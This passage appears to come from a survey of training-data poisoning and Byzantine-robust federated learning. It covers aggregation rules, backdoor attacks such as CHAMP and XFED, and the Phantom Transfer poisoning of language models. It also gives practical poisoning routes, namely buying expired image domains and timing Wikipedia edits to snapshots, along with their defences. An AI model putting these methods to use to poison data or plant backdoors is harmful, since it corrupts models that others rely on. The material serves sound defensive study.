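In **FLTrust**, the server collects a small trusted dataset, called the root dataset, and computes its own update from it. It then gives each client's update a trust score based on its cosine similarity to the server's update. Updates count towards the result if they point in a similar direction to the server's, and count for little or nothing otherwise. In the example, the server's update would presumably be positive, so the similarity would be 1 for the honest agencies and −1 for the attackers.

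The proof that no rule works when half the clients are malicious assumes that the server has only the clients' updates, so it doesn't cover FLTrust. If the server's own data points to +1, the server has a reason to prefer the five agencies that sent +1. The result still depends on the quality of the root dataset. If that dataset contains no student rooms, the server may give little weight to an honest agency that specialises in them.

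### What happens when honest clients disagree

Suppose all nine participating agencies are honest. Seven send +1, and two with unusual flats send −4. The average is (7 − 8) / 9, or about −0.11, so *w* should hardly move. But a rule that drops the two most extreme updates returns +1, as do the median, the geometric median and Krum. Under any of these rules, the two agencies with unusual flats have no influence on the model.

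Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that this happens in real training. They divided handwritten digits from MNIST among 20 honest clients. Each client held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In a second test, all digits were equally common, but 5 of 25 clients were malicious and copied the updates of one honest client. The table gives the trained model's accuracy.

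| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Five clients copy an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the first test, the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. In the second, the copies were identical to an honest client's update, so no filter could tell them from the original. The copies gave that client's data six times the weight of any other honest client's. All four robust rules did worse than plain averaging, though centred clipping did only slightly worse. When all clients had similar data, every rule scored above 97 per cent in the first test and above 90 per cent in the second.

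#### The lower bound

Better rules can reduce this problem but not remove it. Let *G*² be a limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, whatever the model's parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a final model at which the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is smaller than about

(*f* / *n*) × *G*².

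A squared gradient of zero would mean training had reached a minimum or another flat point. More rounds of training don't help, because a server can't tell two unusual honest clients from two attackers imitating them.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that often no fixed *G* exists, even for simple models. In the rent model, suppose half the honest agencies let one-room flats, half let three-room flats, and *w* = 3 fits all their data. The gradients are 2(*w* − 3) for the first half and 18(*w* − 3) for the second. They are equal at *w* = 3, but the difference between them grows without limit as *w* moves away from 3.

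The paper therefore allows the disagreement to grow with the mean gradient:

average squared distance ≤ *G*² + *B*² × ‖mean gradient‖².

Here the mean gradient is 10(*w* − 3) and each agency differs from it by 8(*w* − 3), so *B*² = 64/100 = 0.64. As long as honest clients also disagree somewhat at the minimum, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all problems with a given *B* unless

*f* / *n* < 1 / (2 + *B*²).

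With *B* = 0, the limit is one half, as before. With *B*² = 0.64, it is about 38 per cent. The smallest error an algorithm can guarantee is proportional to *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*), so it rises steeply near the limit. With 100 clients and *B*² = 0.64, raising *f* from 10 to 35 makes this error 34 times as large.

The proof uses three groups of clients. The first *f* have steep losses with a minimum at a distant point *z*. The last *f* have equally steep losses with a minimum at 0. The clients in between have nearly flat losses, also with a minimum at 0. If the last group is Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients lies towards *z*, and if the first group is Byzantine, it lies at 0. The server sees the same losses in both cases, so whatever model it chooses is wrong in at least one. A larger *B* permits flatter losses in the middle group, which gives those clients less influence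 on where the best model lies.

However, Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach an exact optimum despite some Byzantine clients when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because all the honest gradients then shrink to zero together. The agencies with one-room and three-room flats are an example, since *w* = 3 suits them all.

#### Mixing updates first

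A server can make honest updates more alike by averaging updates in groups before it applies a robust rule. Bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly divides the updates into groups of *s* and gives the rule only each group's average. This cuts the variance between honest updates by a factor of *s*, but one attacker can contaminate a whole group's average, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs can rise by the same factor.

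To tolerate one attacker among the nine agencies in the earlier example, the server can divide them at random into three groups of three and take the median of the group averages. If all nine are honest, the two unusual agencies land in different groups three times out of four. The group averages are then −0.67, −0.67 and 1, so the median is −0.67. Otherwise the two share a group and the median is still 1. The expected result is −0.25, which is much closer to the honest average of −0.11 than the ordinary median of 1 is, but the result in any single round can be far from that average.

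Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method in *Fixing by Mixing*, removes the randomness. It replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself. With *f* = 1, each +1 becomes 0.375, the average of all seven +1s and one −4, and each −4 becomes −0.25. The median of the mixed updates is always 0.375. With *f* = 2, the method returns +1, because the server must now allow for both unusual agencies being attackers.

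The gain is easiest to see in the rule's coefficient, κ. After enough training, the squared gradient is at most about 4κ*G*². The next table gives κ for 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. The values are calculated from the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing*, which leave out constant factors.

| Rule | Formula, with *r* = *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | *r* | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | *r*(1 + *r*) | 0.14 |
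| Krum | 1 + *r* | 1.13 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | (1 + *r*)² | 1.27 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient falls to zero as the number of attackers does, but the coefficients of Krum and the medians stay at about 1, which is why Krum and the medians did so badly in the test without attackers. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces their coefficients to the order of *f* / *n*, which matches the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues also report that mixing gave clearly better results than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

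### Attackers who stay within the honest spread

The guarantees limit how far Byzantine clients can move the result in one round, but they allow an error of up to κ times the spread of the honest updates. In 2019, *A Little Is Enough* exploited this with small shifts. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that such a bias is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates until training fails. In 2020, Fang and colleagues tailored the malicious updates to the server's aggregation rule.

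Both attacks assumed that malicious clients work together. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested whether this is necessary. Each of their malicious clients works alone, without knowing the aggregation rule or seeing anyone else's updates. It computes an honest update and shifts it against the direction of training. To hide the shift, it uses the changes in the shared model between rounds to estimate how much honest updates vary. A fifth of the clients were malicious in the main tests, and the data was mostly similar across clients.

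In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) studied backdoors instead of general damage. They present CHAMP, an attack by one client out of ten. After every round, the attacker tests whether the new shared model has absorbed some of the backdoor. If so, the attacker pushes the backdoor harder; otherwise, it keeps its next update closer to the shared model. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel white square, and all clients had similar data.

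The table shows the accuracy lost to the stronger version of XFED, in percentage points, and the success rate of a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with and without CHAMP's adjustments. A dash means the researchers didn't report that combination.

| Rule | Accuracy lost, MNIST | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor by ordinary poisoning | Backdoor by CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 50.6% | – |
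| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Krum | – | – | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Geometric median | – | – | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | – | – |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | – | – |

Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores, and FLAME looks for clusters of similar updates. Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED gets past every defence they tested except FLTrust. The model did lose accuracy under all the others, but by very different amounts. On MNIST, the median and Multi-Krum kept it above 80 per cent accuracy, while FLAME did hardly better than plain averaging. The newer, more complicated defences were often weaker. Older attacks also lowered accuracy. With a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the one from 2019 lowered it by 38.6 points and the one from 2020 by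 52.4, slightly more than XFED did.

The ranking of the rules changes against CHAMP. The backdoor worked 83 per cent of the time against Multi-Krum, one of the better rules for protecting accuracy. Krum made the model easier to backdoor than plain averaging did, because other clients' updates don't dilute the one it chooses. With Bulyan, which adds a trimmed mean to Krum, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.8 to 82.1 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, CHAMP did no better than ordinary poisoning against the median, and the backdoor worked in about a fifth of cases. The geometric median offered no protection on that dataset, as even ordinary poisoning succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time.

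For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues report the result from whichever of three ways of measuring closeness worked best for the attacker, so an attacker who didn't know the aggregation rule would probably do somewhat worse. Neither study tested centred clipping.

#### Why Krum and the median differ on backdoors

The rent model suggests why Krum is so exposed. The honest agencies send 0 for *v*, the parameter tied to the odd phrase. Suppose the five honest agencies send the same updates for *w* as before, and the two malicious ones both send 1.15 for *w* and −0.1 for *v*. The malicious updates are identical and lie among the honest ones, so they have the lowest score (0.025, against 0.0325 for the best honest update). Krum returns one of them, which moves *v* by −0.1, and enough such rounds complete the backdoor.

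The coordinate-wise median is computed separately for each parameter. For *v*, the values are five zeros and two of −0.1, so the median is 0. It would also be 0 if the two agencies were honest housing associations whose cheap flats really did carry the phrase, so the same property that protects against a backdoor also harms unusual clients. In a real network, honest updates to most parameters aren't exactly zero, so the attacker can still shift the median somewhat.

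An aggregation rule that meets the definition of tolerance may still let a backdoor through, because the definition only limits the distance between the result and the honest average. A backdoor may need only a small change in a direction where honest clients have little data. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore limit their claims to overall accuracy and call defence against targeted backdoors an open problem.

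### Newer defences bring in outside information

FLTrust's results suggest that trusted data is useful, and several recent defences build on the idea. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use a root dataset to compute a reference direction. The server turns clients' updates towards this direction, more strongly the more they deviate from it. Because it doesn't discard deviating updates, an honest client whose updates are unusual keeps some influence. The researchers prove that training converges even when clients' data differs, without the usual limit on the share of malicious clients.

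Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who try to make the model unfair as well as inaccurate, for instance by swapping the recorded gender in their training data. Their defence, *GuardFed*, adds synthetic examples to a small clean dataset and trains a reference model on the result. The server scores each client's model on how close it is to the reference model and how equally it treats different groups, and aggregates only the updates that score high enough.

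*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on trusted clients instead of trusted data, with at least two clients known to be honest. The server reduces all the updates to the two directions in which they vary most and groups those that are close together, using the distance between the known honest clients to help set the threshold. A small generator then creates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These points can connect the group to honest updates that were first treated as outliers, so the server can include them in a second pass. The method is designed to handle attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, a tactic that makes rules assuming a fixed number of attackers less reliable.

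Each of these papers reports that its own defence beats older ones, and they disagree about FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues found that FLTrust was the only defence to withstand XFED, losing less than 9 points of accuracy on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues say that defences based on trusted server data degrade severely when attackers change their behaviour between rounds. Xiao and colleagues object that FLTrust has no convergence guarantee when clients' data differs. Most of the XFED tests used similar data for every client, which suits FLTrust because it relies on honest updates pointing the same way. Its good results are therefore weaker evidence that it would protect systems of hospitals or phones with very different data.

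Mouri and colleagues also object that a root dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server shouldn't hold clients' data. This objection doesn't always hold, because a company could pay volunteers for a few hundred examples without touching its users' data. It is more serious when the task needs data the server can't easily collect, such as rare medical cases. A root dataset that lacks those cases is of little use for judging the clients that have them.

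### Combining robust and secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, but the median, trimmed mean and Krum need the individual updates, as does FLTrust, which measures each update's direction. An operator who wants to both hide and filter updates must change the aggregation rule, reveal more about the updates, or find another way to do the computation.

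Centred clipping is the easiest of these rules to adapt to secure aggregation, because its result is an average of clipped differences. Each client could clip its own difference from the running estimate, and secure aggregation could add up the results. The geometric median could be adapted similarly, since each pass of the usual approximation is a weighted average. But a malicious client wouldn't clip honestly or report its true weight, so the server would need proof that each hidden value obeys the limit. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) report in *DSFL* that an existing system, ELSA, provides such range proofs using two servers that must not collude, though they describe it as less efficient than their own design.

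A second option is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the groups' averages, much like bucketing. Smaller groups make the rule more robust but give clients less privacy. If 1 per cent of clients are malicious and each group has 10 members, about 10 per cent of groups contain an attacker, which a median can tolerate, but each client is hidden among only nine others. With 100 members, 63 per cent of groups contain an attacker, and the median's guarantee no longer holds.

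Two servers can also split the work of aggregation. In an earlier scheme called LSFL, each client adds random noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other, so neither server receives the true update. The second server measures how far each noisy update is from the overall average and sends the differences to the first. Herath and colleagues found that a single dishonest client can break this privacy protection by telling the first server what it sent to the second. The first server can then work out the average, use it to recover the noisy updates that the other clients sent to the second server, and so work out every client's true update.

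Their replacement, DSFL, splits updates differently and credits or penalizes clients according to how far their groups deviate. Its reported overhead is 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. It still requires both servers to follow the protocol. The malicious clients in the tests sent random noise or trained on flipped labels. Those attacks are much easier to detect than updates designed to stay within the spread of honest updates, so the tests don't establish how well the filter would work against CHAMP or XFED.

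The most general solution is secure multi-party computation, in which several servers jointly compute a function without any of them seeing the inputs. Herath and colleagues describe a three-party system that selects the most trustworthy updates this way and reportedly loses little accuracy even when half the clients are Byzantine. They think such systems may be too demanding for phones and other small devices. Ordinary secure aggregation is already demanding for these devices, because the number of pairwise masks grows with the square of the number of clients.

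## Whether attackers can get the access these attacks assume

Most experiments on adversarial learning start with the attacker's material already in place. For example, the researchers put 250 documents into the pretraining data themselves, or make a fifth of the clients in a federated system malicious. Such experiments show what the material does once it is there, but not whether an outsider could get it there, what that would cost or whether anyone has tried.

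*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports no known real attack on a web-scale dataset. One explanation they offer is that earlier research had ignored how an attacker would get corrupted data in. In slides for a talk of the same title, Carlini (2023) remarked that there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. The paper describes two ways an attacker with little money or skill could insert corrupted data into web-scale datasets.

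### Expired domains in image datasets

Most maintainers of collections with hundreds of millions of captioned pictures publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because the pictures themselves are too large and legally too awkward to distribute. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, and they can change after the list is published. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data. The attacker can't change the captions, so the attack resembles clean-label poisoning.

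"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of each by buying expired domains for $60 a year or less. That is about 40,000 of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent, depending on the dataset, though its table gives slightly lower figures. Old datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its pictures, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers took to compile it.

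These shares are more than large enough for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60 per cent of cases. Attacks intended to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

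Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received, returning only error messages. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90 per cent of the addresses they controlled, including some on each of the six domains. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

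The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the method, by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of the about 4 million domains there that had at least one changed picture, so they could have missed a small attack.

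### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Vandalism there usually disappears within minutes, but a false edit that is online when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it a minute later.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a given article:

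expected copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the program took to reach the article last time).

If the copying program reached an article five hours after it started last time, it will probably do so again. Most predictions made this way were correct to within about half an hour. The researchers allowed another half hour because the previous copying time was itself uncertain. About 32 per cent of the reversals they studied came more than an hour after the edit, so many false edits would last long enough to be copied.

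After accounting for edits that would come too late or disappear too early, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits, and they did not account for limits on how fast one person can edit or blocks on suspicious addresses.

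The 6.5 per cent is a share of articles, and the poisoned share of a training set would be far smaller. English Wikipedia made up 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, so even an attacker who replaced the entire text of 6.5 per cent of the articles would control only about 0.1 per cent of the Pile. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports lasting effects at that share, but an attacker could hardly replace hundreds of thousands of articles without anyone noticing. Poisoning Wikipedia is much more plausible for attacks that need only a few hundred documents.

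### Which weaknesses remain

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that practically no other file will match. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they recorded, an option to check these hashes. The option stops split-view poisoning for anyone who uses it.

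Checking hashes also rejects harmless pictures, because websites change files for innocent reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file, so a user who required a match would lose more than half of the available pictures. Three further datasets, released after the first version of the study, had no hashes.

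For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They notified Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report a fix. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's engineers track their work, mentioned a new system for making the snapshots, so the old timings may no longer apply. A developer can also avoid the latest edits by using an old snapshot, as the Olmo team did.

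Neither remedy works for general web text. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare a page with, and no editors to reverse a false change. But attackers also have less certainty there, because they don't know whether a crawler will visit their page, whether the developer's filters will keep it or whether later training will preserve its effect. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to put a backdoor into a language model of any size. That overstates the finding, because Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data.

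### Systems that learn from their users

When a company invites the public to supply training data, an attacker can contribute some without needing an expired domain. The clearest documented case is Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

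This attack meets all three conditions of adversarial learning. The spammers acted against Google's wishes, changed labels that went into training and wanted the next filter to let their messages through. They needed many accounts but no special access. However, the description comes from Google, the defender, which did not say how much spam got through as a result.

Tay is more famous but harder to classify. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and F-Secure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* calls Tay a rare real example. But users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which manipulates a finished system's input rather than its training. Microsoft never published a detailed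 technical account of how the conversations changed the model. The incident would count as an attack on training if Tay learned from the conversations and users intended it to, but the messages alone don't prove either.

The VirusTotal case leaves even more questions unanswered. VirusTotal scans submitted files with many antivirus programs, and security companies use its samples and verdicts. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue reports that researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of submissions from one family of ransomware, which locks victims' files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of a single file. Some variants wouldn't run, but antivirus programs still assigned them to the same family.

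A classifier trained on these files might learn to associate harmless features with ransomware. ATLAS lists the case as poisoning, and whoever submitted the files certainly had the necessary access. But nobody knows who that was or what they wanted, and someone testing the tool could have left the same traces. There is also no public evidence that a model trained on the files became worse. The case shows that an attacker could have got the access, but the evidence doesn't establish the intent that the definition requires.

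### Propaganda that chatbots may have found by search

The Pravda network is a large group of websites and social media accounts that spread pro-Russian claims. According to ExecutiveGov, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described it as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

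These findings don't show that the claims entered training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a citation to a page usually comes from such a search. If the false claim appears only in the retrieved page, the attack is a test-time attack. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition than NewsGuard did. In their tests of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They think this happened mainly because obscure questions lacked better sources, and found little support for the idea that the network had shaped the models themselves.

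The two studies asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. To find out whether training played a part, researchers would have to turn off search and compare the model with one trained on the same data without the network's pages, which only the developers can easily do. The campaign counts as adversarial learning if its operators published the pages to influence future models, but not if they wanted only to reach readers and search engines.

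A stunt from February 2026 shows how quickly search can have this effect. The discussion at Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a fake article on his own website, ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim and citing the article. The chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a large model on it and release the model.

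### Artists and protesters

Artists who publish their own pictures already have some of the access an attacker needs. Nightshade, a program from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets them use it to disrupt image generators. It makes small changes to a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model trained on it learns features of something else, such as a cat. This is similar to the feature collision method described earlier. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL for a single prompt. So few are enough because even a huge dataset may contain relatively few pictures of any one thing.

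To get that result, the researchers themselves trained models on the altered pictures. An artist can't choose which pictures a company collects or how it filters and resizes them. The use of Nightshade therefore shows that many people are willing to try poisoning, but it isn't evidence that they have damaged a commercial model.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a broader protest movement in 2026, whose members want to flood the web with misleading text or upload corrupted information so that future models become less useful. Those who act on this also meet the definition. TechRadar reports no measured effect on any model and notes that AI companies filter and review their data. General sabotage is also difficult because its effect depends on the share of false material in the training data.

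TechRadar argues that models for hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The point about narrower datasets is plausible. If a specialised model learns about a rare disease from 50 documents, one false document matters much more than it would in a large web collection. But a hospital's private records are harder for a stranger to reach than a public website, so a smaller dataset doesn't always mean an easier attack.

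### How many phones an attacker could control

In federated learning, the dispute is mainly about how many clients an attacker can control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research had assumed far more malicious clients than a deployed system would face. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Leading attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations.

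An attacker could rent access to hacked devices, infect a popular app, or buy phones for about $25 each and bypass their protections. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the company changed its software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team able to do this could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10 per cent of clients, but would probably also control the server and so have no need to attack through clients.

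They propose the following limits for systems that run on phones and similar devices:

| | Earlier research on general damage | What they consider realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to 10 billion |
| Clients selected per round | All | A small fraction |
| Clients that poison their data | 20 to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Clients that send malicious updates | 20 to 50% | At most 0.01% |

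Attackers can use fewer devices to send malicious updates than to supply false data, because they have to break into a device to send malicious updates but can enter false data through normal use. Breaking into even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would mean compromising 100,000 of them, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a government probably could.

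The researchers then tested attacks at these shares on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase), with between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated clients. The next table gives the model's accuracy when the server used a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% send malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
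| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from malicious updates. When the server used a simple defence, such as clipping long updates, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack at these shares caused a loss of more than about 1 percentage point. Limiting how many examples each client could contribute was also effective against poisoned data.

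The plain average did fairly well because the server rarely selected an attacker. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about one round in 200 will include at least one attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say real systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39 per cent of rounds would include an attacker.

Their measure also makes plain averaging look better than it is. They report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, even though they acknowledge that a single malicious update, if large enough, completely ruins an averaged model. A company would benefit from that highest accuracy only if it noticed the damage and had kept an earlier version. The results are therefore good evidence for defences that need little computation, such as clipping, but weak evidence that a server needs no defence.

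Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that small groups of banks or hospitals are protected by contracts and professional security rather than by large numbers of participants. An attacker would have to stay inside an institution's systems for a long time, or persuade an institution to risk legal action. They consider this so unlikely that they tested only poisoned data, which had no effect. Their reasoning doesn't rule out a dishonest employee at one member institution.

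### Replies to the argument

Some researchers reply that an attacker doesn't need real phones. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), the attacker runs fake clients, which software can imitate cheaply. The tests assume one fake client for every five genuine ones, so a system with a billion phones would have to accept 200 million fakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues had instead assumed that the company could keep out fake accounts. Whether it can depends on how well it verifies devices, which neither simulation measures.

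Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating thousands of hacked phones is impractical. In their scenario, malware spreads through malicious apps or compromised software updates, recognises when a phone takes part in federated learning and alters the model updates it sends, all without contacting anyone. Real malware has done comparable things. Triada took deep control of Android phones, and Joker secretly stole data through malicious apps. The scenario removes the need for coordination but only partly explains how an attacker could control enough phones. A fifth of the clients were malicious in their main tests. To match that share in a system with a million clients, the malware would need to infect 200,000 devices that take part in training.

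A stronger objection is that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They acknowledge that poisoned data which doesn't lower it can still implant a backdoor. The word-prediction backdoor by Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked half the time with 0.01 per cent of the clients malicious, which is the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic. The server used no defence in that test and the system was fairly small, so the result doesn't predict what would happen to a large commercial one. But it shows that a realistic share of malicious clients can be enough to implant a backdoor, even though it seems too small to lower overall accuracy.

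Neither side has measured an attack on a deployed system. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because companies don't release their own, and the attack on Gboard that Mouri and colleagues describe is hypothetical.

Language models trained across the internet may offer easier access, since some projects invite strangers to join. One example is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect released in 2025. Volunteers' computers generated answers for reinforcement learning, while other machines checked the answers and computed the updates. An outsider could therefore supply training data but couldn't send an arbitrary update, which gave strangers less power than they have in ordinary federated learning.

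### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Ten organisations said poisoning would do the most harm, more than chose any other attack, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. These answers don't show how often poisoning happens.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared researchers' assumptions with the systems 271 practitioners used. It found that every kind of attack it considered could apply to some real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than an outsider would have. This partly supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' complaint, though the study covers industry in general, not just federated learning.

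In 2025 guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told organisations to verify where their data comes from and check its quality, according to ExecutiveGov. Organisations without records of their data's origin and quality would struggle to recognise a poisoning attack, so the small number of reported incidents could mean that attacks are rare or that few organisations can detect them.

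## Finding, removing and ruling out manipulation

A defence against manipulated training can be designed to keep poison out of the training data, to find it in the data, to find its effect in the finished model, or to prove that a limited amount of it could not have changed an answer. A tool that does one of these may be useless for the others. For instance, careful records of training data don't help someone who downloads a finished model without its data.

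### Keeping poison out

The basic tool is a provenance record, which lists who supplied each item, when they supplied it, and a hash of its content. A developer who checks the hashes before training will notice if anyone has swapped a file since the supplier made the record. If one item later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can also look up everything else from the same source.

This assumes that the source was honest. If a letting agency submits a false rent, the hash will still match and the record will be in order, so someone also has to vet the sources. In their final report on TrojAI, the US intelligence community's programme on backdoored models, Reese and colleagues say it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it relies on. They still recommend rigorous data sourcing and provenance checks, combined with other safeguards.

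### Finding poison in the data

An outlier filter removes examples that differ too much from others with the same label. In the earlier example of a score-based filter, the honest benign items scored 1, 2 and 3. If an attacker adds one item that scores 12, the benign mean becomes 4.5. The added item is 7.5 from that mean, more than twice as far as any honest item, so it is easy to spot. If the attacker adds three such items, the mean becomes 7. The honest item that scored 1 is then the furthest from the mean, at a distance of 6, while the poisoned items are only 5 away.

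To find poisoned pictures and text, defenders can examine the list of numbers that a neural network computes from each example. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering sorts the lists into groups to find one that doesn't belong. Both methods rely on the network computing distinguishably different numbers for poisoned and clean examples, and on most of the data being clean.

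In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned data that doesn't stand out. They fine-tuned language models on ordinary requests paired with short, harmless-looking answers. Another model had written the answers, which carried a preference for a certain person, country or religion without openly mentioning it. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference, even when they came from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers.

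None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped this attack. One defence used a language model to judge the examples. Even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked, it caught at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned ones. Two of the filters did work against a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, catching every poisoned example.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's choice when asked for its favourite, across 50 versions of the question. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

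| Attacker's choice | 10% of examples removed at random | Informed judge | Spectral signatures | All answers reworded | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 72% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 78% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 65% | 22% | 0% |
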